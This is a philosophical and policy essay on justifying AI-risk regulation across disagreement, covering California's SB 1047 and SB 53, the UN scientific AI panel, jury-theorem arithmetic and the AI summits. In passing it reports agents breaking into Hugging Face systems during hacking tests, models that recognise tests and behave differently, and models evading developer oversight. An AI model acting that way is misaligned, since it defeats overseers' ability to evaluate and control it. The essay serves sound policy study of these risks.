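Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that wrote into law what large AI companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The opponents the Assembly committee quoted did not argue that extinction was unlikely. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, said the bill regulated a technology instead of its risky uses, imposed vague duties and made developers liable for misuse they could not foresee. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, thought the bill would entrench the largest companies. Developers who let anyone download their models feared having to build in a kill switch.

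Legislators met some of these objections by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls and dropping a provision that asked developers to judge a model's dangers before it existed. But most of the objections were to the proposed remedy, so stronger evidence about extinction would not have answered them.

### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to using cost and computation to decide which models the law covered. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would impose strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He wanted a framework based on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

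Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In a statement published by Wiener's office, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that catastrophic threats may appear quickly and that the veto was therefore a gamble with public safety.

Newsom can reasonably both ask for evidence and refuse to wait for a catastrophe only if useful evidence, such as test results and near misses, can arrive before one. Someone has to collect that evidence, and SB 1047 would have made developers collect some of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, remarked that the bill's safeguards mostly came down to having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it. That fairly describes the safety protocol but understates the bill, which would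 also have required audits and banned some releases.

### A report that did not settle the risk

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, how the state should regulate these systems. The group published a draft in March 2025 and revised it after public comment, and the Governor's Office released the final report that June (California Governor's Office, 2025). The group sorted risks into malicious use, malfunction and effects on society as a whole. Industry Insider's *State Releases Frontier AI Policy Study Amid Looming Threat of Federal Limits* describes how the group urged early action because some harms might be irreversible.

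The group's immediate priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Someone can support all three without accepting any estimate of the chance of extinction, and each would produce information that could improve those estimates. The group could therefore recommend action while experts still disagreed about the most extreme risks.

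Legislative staff describe this difficulty as an "evidence dilemma" in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), borrowing the term from an international scientific report. Governments may adopt useless measures if they act early on limited evidence, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may come too late. Collecting evidence is a sensible response, but it favours B over A, because developers keep building while the state learns, as B wanted.

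### The law that passed

The new law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, the model must also do one of three things:

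- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out risks from information that is already public in a similar form and from lawful activity by the federal government.

Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report when releasing it. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not punish safety staff for reporting a serious danger, or make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable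 and made in good faith.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must summarise their risk assessments for each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from them for each violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of their annual revenue.

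SB 53 has no release ban, shutdown duty or compulsory audits. The Assembly committee reported that legislators had planned audits from 2030 and penalties of up to $10 million, but cut both to address opponents' objections. They kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so Newsom's complaint about smaller models applies equally to the law he signed. He could reply that such a gap does less harm in a law that gathers information than in one that decides which models people may use.

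Supporters of SB 53 included a state oversight commission, a large trade union and groups worried about AI going rogue, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The developer Anthropic backed the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The Senate approved the final version 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Support was broad, but some of the people and companies the law binds still rejected it.

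### What a person who finds extinction absurd could accept

A person can think AI extinction absurd and still believe that a hacking tool could do a billion dollars of damage. Suppose that complying with the law costs all developers together $20 million a year. It would pay for itself if it prevented one billion-dollar incident every fifty years, and nobody would have to put a value on the survival of humanity. The table sets out how two people who disagree about extinction could both defend the main duties:

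| Duty | Reason for someone who fears extinction | Reason for someone who finds it absurd |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Companies have to plan for losing control of a model | Customers can hold companies to their promises |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Companies cannot hide a danger | Companies cannot deceive investors by exaggerating what their models can do |
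| Report critical incidents | Early failures may warn of worse ones | Investigators can help to prevent similar accidents |
| Assess models used internally | A model might escape control before release | Thieves might steal an unreleased model and use it for cyberattacks |
| Protect employees who report danger | Staff may notice the first signs | Staff can expose fraud and cover-ups |
| Give legislators yearly summaries | They can tighten the law in time | They can repeal it if little happens |

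People who fear extinction also dislike fraud and want to prevent accidents, so both sides can accept the sceptic's reasons. Those reasons give most of these duties a consensus justification. Where the reasons do not overlap, the justification depends on convergence, with each side supporting the law for its own reasons. For example, a company that already published a safety framework could support the law because its competitors would now have to publish one too, a reason that might not matter at all to a campaigner who feared extinction.

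A sceptic would find it hardest to accept the duty to assess whether a model might get round its developer's oversight. Someone who thinks this impossible has no reason to accept that clause on its own, but may put up with an assessment they consider pointless for the sake of the rest of the law. On Gaus and Vallier's test, whether the law is justified can therefore depend on whether citizens judge it clause by clause or as a whole. Judging it as a whole makes agreement easier, but it also lets legislators attach an unpopular measure to a popular one.

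### Agreement without a shared theory

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases in which people agree on a rule or decision without agreeing on the theory behind it. Two judges might agree that a landlord must repair a staircase, one because tenants have a right to safety and the other because repairs cost less than injuries. They can decide the case without discussing which theory of law is correct.

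In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to the divide between scholars who worry mainly about present harms from AI, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry mainly about more distant ones, including catastrophe. They recommended such agreements where a disagreement looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent. For example, both camps could support restrictions on AI-generated disinformation without first settling which danger is greater. They cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a precedent.

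A rule can have incompletely theorised agreement without convergence justification, or the reverse, though the two are easy to confuse. Convergence is a standard for judging whether each person has sufficient reason to accept a rule, and a rule can meet it while people argue openly about all their reasons. Incompletely theorised agreement, Sunstein's idea, is a way of reaching decisions that leaves the deepest reasons unsettled. People may agree in this way only because they are tired or afraid, and then the rule may still not be justified to them.

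To work for sceptics, the proposal must give them a positive reason to accept a rule. Both groups of scholars wanted some AI policy, but a sceptic may want none. Stix and Maas also admit that their proposal rests on a contestable assumption, that AI issues are urgent. Many sceptics would contest it. Reasons such as preventing fraud help because they don't depend on how soon a dangerous system might appear.

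### Vague promises and missing near misses

An incompletely theorised agreement may settle only on vague principles. Stix and Maas consider this the worst outcome because it hides the disagreement without changing what anyone does. SB 53 runs some risk of this. The Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for companies' disclosures. Each company decides what to test and how much risk to accept, and because it can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to make few precise promises. Publishing the frameworks reduces this problem somewhat, because outsiders can compare them and a company that materially changes its own must publish a justification within 30 days.

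Stix and Maas also warn that such agreements can be brittle, since nobody has worked out when they will break down. The law's rules on incidents are an example. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. The agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 caused none of these, as far as anyone has reported. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue over whether the break-ins met those conditions. SB 1047 would have required developers to report any critical failure of their controls that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

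The narrower definition suits B, whose officials think like insurers and want recorded losses. But it leaves out the near misses that A's officials would use as warnings. B also has reason to want near misses recorded, because they would show how often safeguards hold.

California's Office of Emergency Services will produce its first summary of reported incidents from 1 January 2027. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect the same day, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York law also requires developers to register, which California's SB 53 does not. A sceptic could accept registration too, since investigators need to know whom to contact after an accident.

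### Measures that only the catastrophe claim supports

A person who finds the idea of extinction from AI absurd could also accept some of the measures that California dropped, such as a ban on releasing dangerous models or a duty to hire an auditor. Neither depends on the catastrophe claim, since governments stop companies from selling medicines that are too dangerous and many investors insist on independent audits. The two measures failed in California because of objections about cost, vagueness and workability.

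Neither California bill proposed a worldwide halt to training. A halt would stop people from building models that have hurt nobody, and preventing ordinary accidents and fraud could not justify that. If A's officials look only for rules that sceptics can accept for their own reasons, they will probably never arrive at a halt, the measure they think matters most.

Disclosure may gradually persuade some sceptics, but the 2023 forecasting project suggests that evidence from the next few years would close little of the gap. Legislators may also think they have dealt with AI once they have passed a modest law. Newsom's worry about a false sense of security seems at least as relevant to SB 53 as to the bill he vetoed. A's officials can support rules like these for the good they do, but they still have to make the case for a halt separately.

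### Candour about reasons and plans

Critics of convergence, including Quong, also raise a sincerity objection. Suppose A's officials want incident reports only because they fear extinction, but talk to B only about accidents and fraud. Even if everything they say is true, B cannot examine their real reason. A's own citizens also cannot tell whether a law is working if they do not know what it is for.

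A convergence theorist can answer that people can support a law for different reasons without hiding them. A could tell B, "We support this because we fear extinction. You don't, but here is why you should want it anyway." Rawls allowed a similar argument, which he called conjecture. People may reason from what they take to be someone else's beliefs, provided they are sincere and do not manipulate the other person.

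By this standard California's legislators did fairly well. SB 53's findings mention loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks, and the Assembly committee quoted a public statement by AI experts about the risk of extinction. But Wiener's summary emphasised innovation and responsible practices, and referred to catastrophic risk without mentioning extinction. Anyone who read only his summary would have poorly understood why some of the bill's supporters cared about it so much.

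The law is less open about evidence. It exempts incident reports, internal risk summaries and employees' reports from the state's public records law, and the public will see only anonymised, combined information. There are good security reasons for this. But if legislators later propose stricter rules because of what those reports contain, sceptics will not be able to check the evidence, and the rules will be harder to justify to them.

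B also needs to know what A plans to do next. B might want a register of chips for its own reasons, but the register would also make a later halt easier to enforce. MIRI publishes its whole sequence of steps towards a halt, which is honest but gives B a reason to refuse the first one. If A kept the later steps to itself, B might agree to something it would have rejected with full information.

A loses less by being honest if it requires fresh consent at every stage. Amendments to SB 53 did something like this by removing the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, but only the Legislature can make them. A sceptic can therefore accept the present duties without giving officials the power to extend them.

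## Scientific panels on AI: justifying the process instead of the verdict

If B's ministers agree to one stage of regulation at a time, somebody has to judge whether the evidence justifies the next stage. B is unlikely to leave that to A's scientists, and A would not leave it to B's. Both governments might trust scientists from many countries whom neither had chosen alone. A would then have to persuade B that these scientists are fair and competent, which is easier than persuading it that the risk is 10 per cent. B would also have a reason to accept their findings even when it disliked them. Two international groups of scientists now assess AI, though neither can make rules.

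### The International AI Safety Report

Governments requested the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first edition came out in January 2025, an interim update that October and a second edition in February 2026, according to *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview in Transformer. The report describes the evidence and does not recommend policies.

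More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition of the report, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Britain has a special position because its government commissioned the report and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

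Nominating an adviser does not commit a government to the findings. IPCC delegates have to agree on every line of a summary, but B could nominate someone here and later dismiss the whole report without contradicting anything its officials had approved. Some governments will not go even that far. The United States backed the 2025 edition but declined to back the 2026 one, as Bengio confirmed when it appeared. China, Britain and the European Union backed the 2026 edition.

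### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus behind the resolution, according to the UN's press service. The panel's 40 members review existing research and write an annual report, and they can publish shorter thematic briefs on urgent matters. Their mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and it covers only non-military AI. That is a serious gap for A and B, since each may be most afraid of what the other's army will build.

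The UN's digital office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them. The General Assembly appointed all 40 on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

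According to the UN's press account of the meeting, the American delegate, who had asked for the vote, called the panel and a related series of government talks a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than regulate technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. In that account she disputes neither the members' expertise nor any finding about AI. Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who he said had close links with Russian state institutions.

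The British delegate asked the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. The resolution had not settled any of this. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for 134 developing countries, says that governments adopted a vague text because they could not agree on a fuller one. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Guterres told the members at their first meeting that they would set their own working methods within a few months, according to the UN's *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

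### What "broad agreement" conceals

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned in its preliminary report, published in July 2026, that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous") with the findings. No member had to endorse every point, so a reader cannot tell whether 39 members or 25 supported a particular sentence, or what the others thought.

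The British delegate had asked for published rules on this matter. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained that the panel had smoothed over disagreement it had a mandate to document. They found no account of what counts as consensus or how members handle minority positions. They also noted that the panel had named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and had published no declarations of members' interests. They did not claim that anyone had captured the panel. In September, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the companies it assesses. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology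 companies.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It concerned the agents that broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's tests of hacking ability that summer. The members concluded that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. They gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control and made no recommendations. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), they also refused to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

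A and B could both accept that. But the release also contains the much bolder claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The members published the brief as an advance unedited version, and Oweke says that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, so the panel's most alarming publication has also had the least scrutiny. A could fairly answer that a brief on an urgent matter is of little use two years late.

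### Estlund on bad verdicts from good procedures

The American philosopher David Estlund explained in *Democratic Authority* (2008) how a decision can bind people who think it mistaken. If a jury convicts a man after a proper trial and the jailer privately believes he is innocent, Estlund thinks the jailer should normally still carry out the sentence because of how the jury reached its verdict. Trials have this authority partly because they tend to find the truth. Fairness alone cannot explain it, since a coin toss would also be fair to the accused and the prosecutor but could not justify sending a man to prison.

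This is epistemic proceduralism. Its two main conditions are that every qualified point of view can accept the procedure and that the procedure does better than chance at reaching correct decisions. Estlund's "qualified" plays the same role as Rawls's "reasonable". It excludes crazy or vicious views, for instance, though he leaves much of the detail open. If several procedures meet both conditions, he prefers the one most likely to reach correct decisions.

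A procedure like this appeals to A because B's ministers could accept it without expecting it to prove them right. They would only need to believe that it does better than chance and that no sensible person has grounds to reject it. Estlund also asks what qualified people could accept, not what governments have accepted. A vote against the panel therefore doesn't by itself show that the panel fails his test, though the reason for the vote might.

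### Peter on fairness without an independent answer

Fabienne Peter defends a purely procedural version in *Democratic Legitimacy* (2009). She argues that a decision is legitimate if it results from a fair process of deliberation, in which people can criticise one another as equals and have to take criticism seriously. The process does not also have to tend towards answers that are correct by some independent standard. Fairness here includes how people treat one another as sources of knowledge.

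On this view, A and B can check whether the panel's members published their methods, answered their critics and recorded dissent, without anyone having to establish how often the panel is right about catastrophes. Most of what Tucker and colleagues want would make these checks easier, including meeting summaries and replies to outside experts.

But if AI is going to kill everyone, a fair discussion that concludes otherwise will not help. There is a correct answer about how likely catastrophe is, whether or not people deliberate well, so A has good reason to care about accuracy as well as fairness. Peter's approach is better suited to choosing which questions to ask. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that deciding what counts as a risk, or which risks come first, is political even for a panel with a "strictly scientific"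 mandate. Tucker and colleagues similarly ask why the panel gave catastrophic risk more room than the harms of existing systems. No fact about AI settles how many pages each subject deserves, and a fair, open way of choosing may be the most anyone can demand.

### A standard for global institutions

Both theories grew out of thinking about democracies, where the same people take part in decisions and live under them. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane wrote *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They thought that the consent of states is too weak a test, since many governments do not represent their people, and that global democracy is too demanding, since there is no world electorate. Their standard combines several conditions, and the UN panel meets some of them better than others:

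| Condition | The UN panel so far |
|---|---|
| Democratic states continue to consent | Many democracies welcomed the panel, but the United States rejected it |
| The institution respects basic rights | Writing reports violates nobody's rights |
| It brings benefits that feasible alternatives would not | Its members come from every region, though the International AI Safety Report covers similar research |
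| Its conduct matches its stated goals and procedures | Its members are supposed to document disagreement, and the preliminary report shows little of it |
| Outsiders can get the information to judge and challenge it | In July 2026 critics could find no published method for settling disagreements |

The secretariat is another reason to doubt the panel's conduct. Oweke reports that governments did not want the UN's digital office to run the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. That office now coordinates it, with staff from other agencies. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the secretariat has no control over the scientific work and the findings do not need UN approval. A published record of who drafted what would let B check this.

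Buchanan and Keohane meant their standard for institutions that make rules and try to get states to follow them. A body that only writes reports can meet a lower standard. But if A wants the panel's findings to decide when a treaty takes effect, the gaps in the table give B reasons to refuse.

### Forty-one votes

One argument that a panel beats chance is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each member is more likely than not to be right, and the members judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its advantage grows with the number of members.

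The UN panel has 40 members, so add one to prevent ties. If each is right with probability *p*, the chance of a correct majority is the chance that at least 21 of the 41 are right:

P = Σ C(41, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(41 − *k*), summed from *k* = 21 to 41

Here C(41, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* members from 41. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. If each is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right 74 per cent of the time. At 45 per cent, the majority's figure falls to 26 per cent, so a large panel can also be much less accurate than its members.

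The size of the majority also matters, and "broad agreement" doesn't specify it. Suppose the 41 members vote 25 to 16 that some danger is real, and each is right 60 per cent of the time whichever answer is true. Each vote in the nine-vote margin multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the whole vote multiplies them by 1.5⁹, or about 38. A's estimate of 10 per cent should then rise to about 81 per cent. If B started at one in a million, its estimate should rise to about one in 26,000. A vote of 31 to 10 would multiply the odds by about 5,000 and raise B's estimate to about 0.5 per cent.

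Even on these generous assumptions, one vote might not make A and B agree. It would change B's view a lot, but B could work out how much only if the panel published the vote count.

### Why nobody knows the panel's reliability

The assumptions are generous because scientists do not reach their views independently. They study the same papers and use the same tests, and many of those tests come from the companies that build the models. Suppose the 41 members belonged to three schools of thought of nearly equal size, and each school always voted as a block. The panel would then amount to three independent voters. If each member were still right 60 per cent of the time, the majority would be right only 65 per cent of the time.

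The panel's members acknowledge this problem, warning that developers design most safety evaluations and decide what to show government experts. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's own claims about what AI can do still rest heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. The two international reports are also not independent, because Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other with the journalist Maria Ressa. If both reach the same conclusion, B should not treat them as two independent confirmations.

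It is harder still to find out what each member's *p* is. An examiner can estimate a doctor's reliability from past diagnoses, but nobody has a set of possible AI catastrophes, some that happened and some that did not, on which to score the panel. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because the domain experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament badly underestimated the speed of AI progress. If the members share an error like that, their *p* might be below one half, say 45 per cent. A vote of 25 to 16 that the danger is real should then lower the odds of it about sixfold, not raise them 38-fold.

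Experts who underestimate AI do little to reassure B. Estlund denied that the jury theorem is a sound basis for democracy's authority. He judged procedures by how well they avoid what he called primary bads, such as war, famine and genocide. Extinction would belong on that list, but no procedure has a record of avoiding it.

The panel's reliability is easier to establish on narrower questions, such as whether a particular agent hid its actions from an evaluator or whether a safeguard worked in a repeated test, because others can check the answers afterwards. B has good grounds to accept the panel's judgement on these questions and to reserve its own about the last step to extinction.

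### From accepting the process to accepting the rule

Even if these doubts are resolved and B's ministers fully accept the panel as a judge of evidence, they could agree with every sentence it has published and still refuse A's limit on training. The panel has not given a probability of extinction or estimated how much a limit would reduce the risk, and it has no mandate to say what reduction would be worth the cost. Like an expert witness, it can provide evidence that both sides trust, but it cannot decide whether B should accept the limit.

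Estlund's argument concerns procedures that produce decisions, so A would need such a procedure. Some governments have begun to work toward one. *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* (dpa-AFX) reports that 22 countries declared on the day of the panel's first brief that AI must remain under human direction and control. Guterres noted their call to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. At a summit in Barbados in November, he asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, with "independent and credible oversight" (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, The Times of Israel, 2026).

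States could agree on the consequences before anyone knows the findings. A and B might sign a treaty under which inspections of large data centres begin if two-thirds of the panel's members conclude that an AI system has escaped its developer's control outside a test. B could sign while expecting the panel never to reach that conclusion. If the panel did reach it, B could not say that A had imposed its own estimate, because B would have chosen the procedure. This is the best case for moving from a justified process to a justified rule, and it works because B also accepted the rule, on the condition that the panel reached that finding.

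If a panel's findings trigger inspections, governments have much stronger reasons to fight over who sits on the panel, and members have reasons to think about politics before they vote. Oweke describes the general difficulty that scientists lose credibility if governments influence them, but governments ignore scientists who pay no attention to political circumstances. States could reduce the pressure by giving findings milder consequences, such as obliging every government to publish a reasoned reply within 90 days. A government could accept that rule even if it thought the panel was badly wrong.

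### Rejecting the process itself

The United States has accepted neither the rule nor the process. On Estlund's account, its objection matters only if a qualified person could hold its reason for objecting. The American delegate argued that governing AI falls outside the UN's mandate. Other governments think she is wrong, but a view about the proper limits of an international organisation is neither crazy nor vicious. If that view counts as qualified, the UN panel fails Estlund's first condition as soon as anyone proposes to give it authority, however good its science is.

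Estlund argues that people can have a duty to obey an authority they wrongly refuse to accept. In his example, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured after a plane crash, and the passenger does not consent to take her orders. Estlund thinks he has a duty to obey anyway, because withholding consent would be wrong. A's ministers might likewise say that Washington's refusal does not free it. But everyone at the crash can see the wreckage, whereas B and the United States dispute whether there is any emergency. A cannot treat their refusal as void because of the emergency until it has shown them that there is one, which the panel was supposed to help it do.

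The objection to the UN's mandate does not explain why Washington withheld its support from the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned outside the UN. Moving the UN panel's work to another organisation might therefore not satisfy Washington.

This refusal has practical effects, too. By one estimate in the preliminary report, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. American companies hold much of the evidence that a panel would need, and only governments can make them hand it over. Two Americans sit on the panel, but they serve in a personal capacity and cannot supply government data. Other countries might make access to their markets conditional on cooperation. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, has argued that companies should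 have to accept a set of security principles before selling in those markets. That may work on companies, but because it is pressure, it needs its own public justification.

### Evidence that comes too late

The panel's members describe the same "evidence dilemma" that California's legislative staff had cited from the International AI Safety Report. A usually cites the dilemma as a reason to act early, but it supports early action only if there is a real chance that the evidence will be late, and one can work out how large that chance must be.

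Take the earlier example of a $100 billion rule that removes a tenth of the extinction risk. If the danger is real, the rule's protection is worth $330 trillion at the same value per life. Suppose that waiting five years would reveal for certain whether the danger is real. Call the probability that it is real *p*, and the probability that the proof would come too late *q*. Waiting almost always saves the $100 billion, and it loses the protection with probability *p* × *q*. It is the better choice when:

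*p* × *q* × $330 trillion < $100 billion, or *q* < 0.03% / *p*

The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put *p* at 0.38 per cent. Someone with that estimate should wait only if the chance that evidence will arrive too late is below about 8 per cent. The median AI expert, at 3 per cent, should wait only if that chance is below 1 per cent. Someone who puts the risk under 0.03 per cent should always wait, because the rule isn't worth its cost to them even now. The calculation favours waiting, because it assumes that five more years would provide certainty, which is unlikely. If B's ministers accept even the superforecasters' estimate, they have to defend the claim that proof will very probably arrive in time.

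That may be hard, because evidence does not always improve with time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists several reasons testing is getting harder. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and the best ones now score almost perfectly on many tests, so the scores no longer distinguish between them. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. If this continues, officials may have less reason to believe test results in 2031 than they do now, even if they have more of them.

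The panel calls the dilemma serious but not insurmountable. It describes private tests that change over time, ways to examine what happens inside a model, and systematic records of incidents after release. B has as much reason as A to want these, since without them B cannot show that its confidence is justified. But independent evaluators need deeper access to the models, and most countries lack the technical staff to use it.

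### Extinction and the claim of democracy

Porter and Gibbons draw a stronger conclusion from stakes like these, arguing that the risk of extinction weakens the case for democracy. A natural argument for this is that people put up with a foolish law partly because they can vote out the politicians who passed it and repeal it, whereas extinction leaves nobody to do either. A majority that ignores a lethal danger also imposes it on a minority that voted to avoid it. If experts could reduce the danger substantially, political equality may not seem a good enough reason to defer to the majority.

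Estlund gives the best-known reply to rule by experts in general. He accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but denies that this gives them authority over the rest. Any proposed group of rulers would also face objections that a qualified person could hold, for example that its members share biases that cancel out their extra knowledge. People have already raised objections of this kind to the UN panel, citing its members' employers, its donors, its Russian nominee and its interest in catastrophe, even though its members do not make decisions.

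The jury theorem does not support rule by experts. On the same assumptions, 10,001 citizens who are each right only 51 per cent of the time would reach the correct majority verdict about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for 41 experts who are each right 60 per cent of the time. If the citizens are each right 49 per cent of the time, their majority is correct only about 2 per cent of the time. Neither figure for citizens is realistic, because people who follow the same news are hardly independent judges. The figures show only that whether experts or voters would do better depends on small differences in reliability, which nobody has measured for this question.

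Against sceptics, Porter and Gibbons's argument has the same weakness as other appeals to high stakes, since one person could cite extinction to set aside a vote and another could cite permanent tyranny. Somebody would have to decide which claim to believe, and if the experts who issued the warning decided, they would be judging their own claim.

The irreversibility of extinction may still justify a smaller departure from ordinary voting. Many legislatures let health officials close a building or recall a medicine at once, subject to later review by courts or elected politicians. A legislature could likewise let a scientific body suspend a training run if inspectors found that a model had evaded its developer's control. The suspension would end after 30 days unless legislators voted to extend it.

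## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi: claims of epistemic injustice on both sides

Even an honest and competent scientific body could fail B if its members had listened only to people like themselves. A's scientists could complain that B's ministers had laughed at their warnings without examining them. People have made both complaints around the four AI summits that governments held from 2023 to 2026. Both are complaints of what philosophers call epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower. If either is sound, a government may owe some people a hearing as well as an argument.

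### Four summits

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Attendance was limited to 100 people from about 30 countries with relatively advanced AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. Twenty-eight countries, including China, India, Brazil and three African states, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), in which they recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They worried most about hacking, biotechnology and disinformation, and they also welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity.

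If B signed, A can remind B's ministers that they agreed catastrophe was possible, though a government that put the risk at one in a million could have signed in good faith.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten rich countries and the European Union signed a leaders' declaration that referred only to a "broad range of risks". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a much more specific statement. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they recognised that a model could pose "severe risks" by helping people make chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for example through deception or by copying itself without permission. They hoped to propose thresholds for such risks before the next summit. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda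 all signed. China took part in the ministers' meetings but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

France hosted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries at its AI summit in February 2025, where President Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity. According to CSIS, 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, signed a short statement on access, jobs, sustainability and cooperation. The results CSIS lists include no thresholds for severe risk.

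Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. A British spokesperson said the government agreed with much of it but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The American government gave no official reasons, according to the Law Gazette, though CSIS reports that it disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence institute, quotes Vice President JD Vance telling the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety", and adds that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused to sign.

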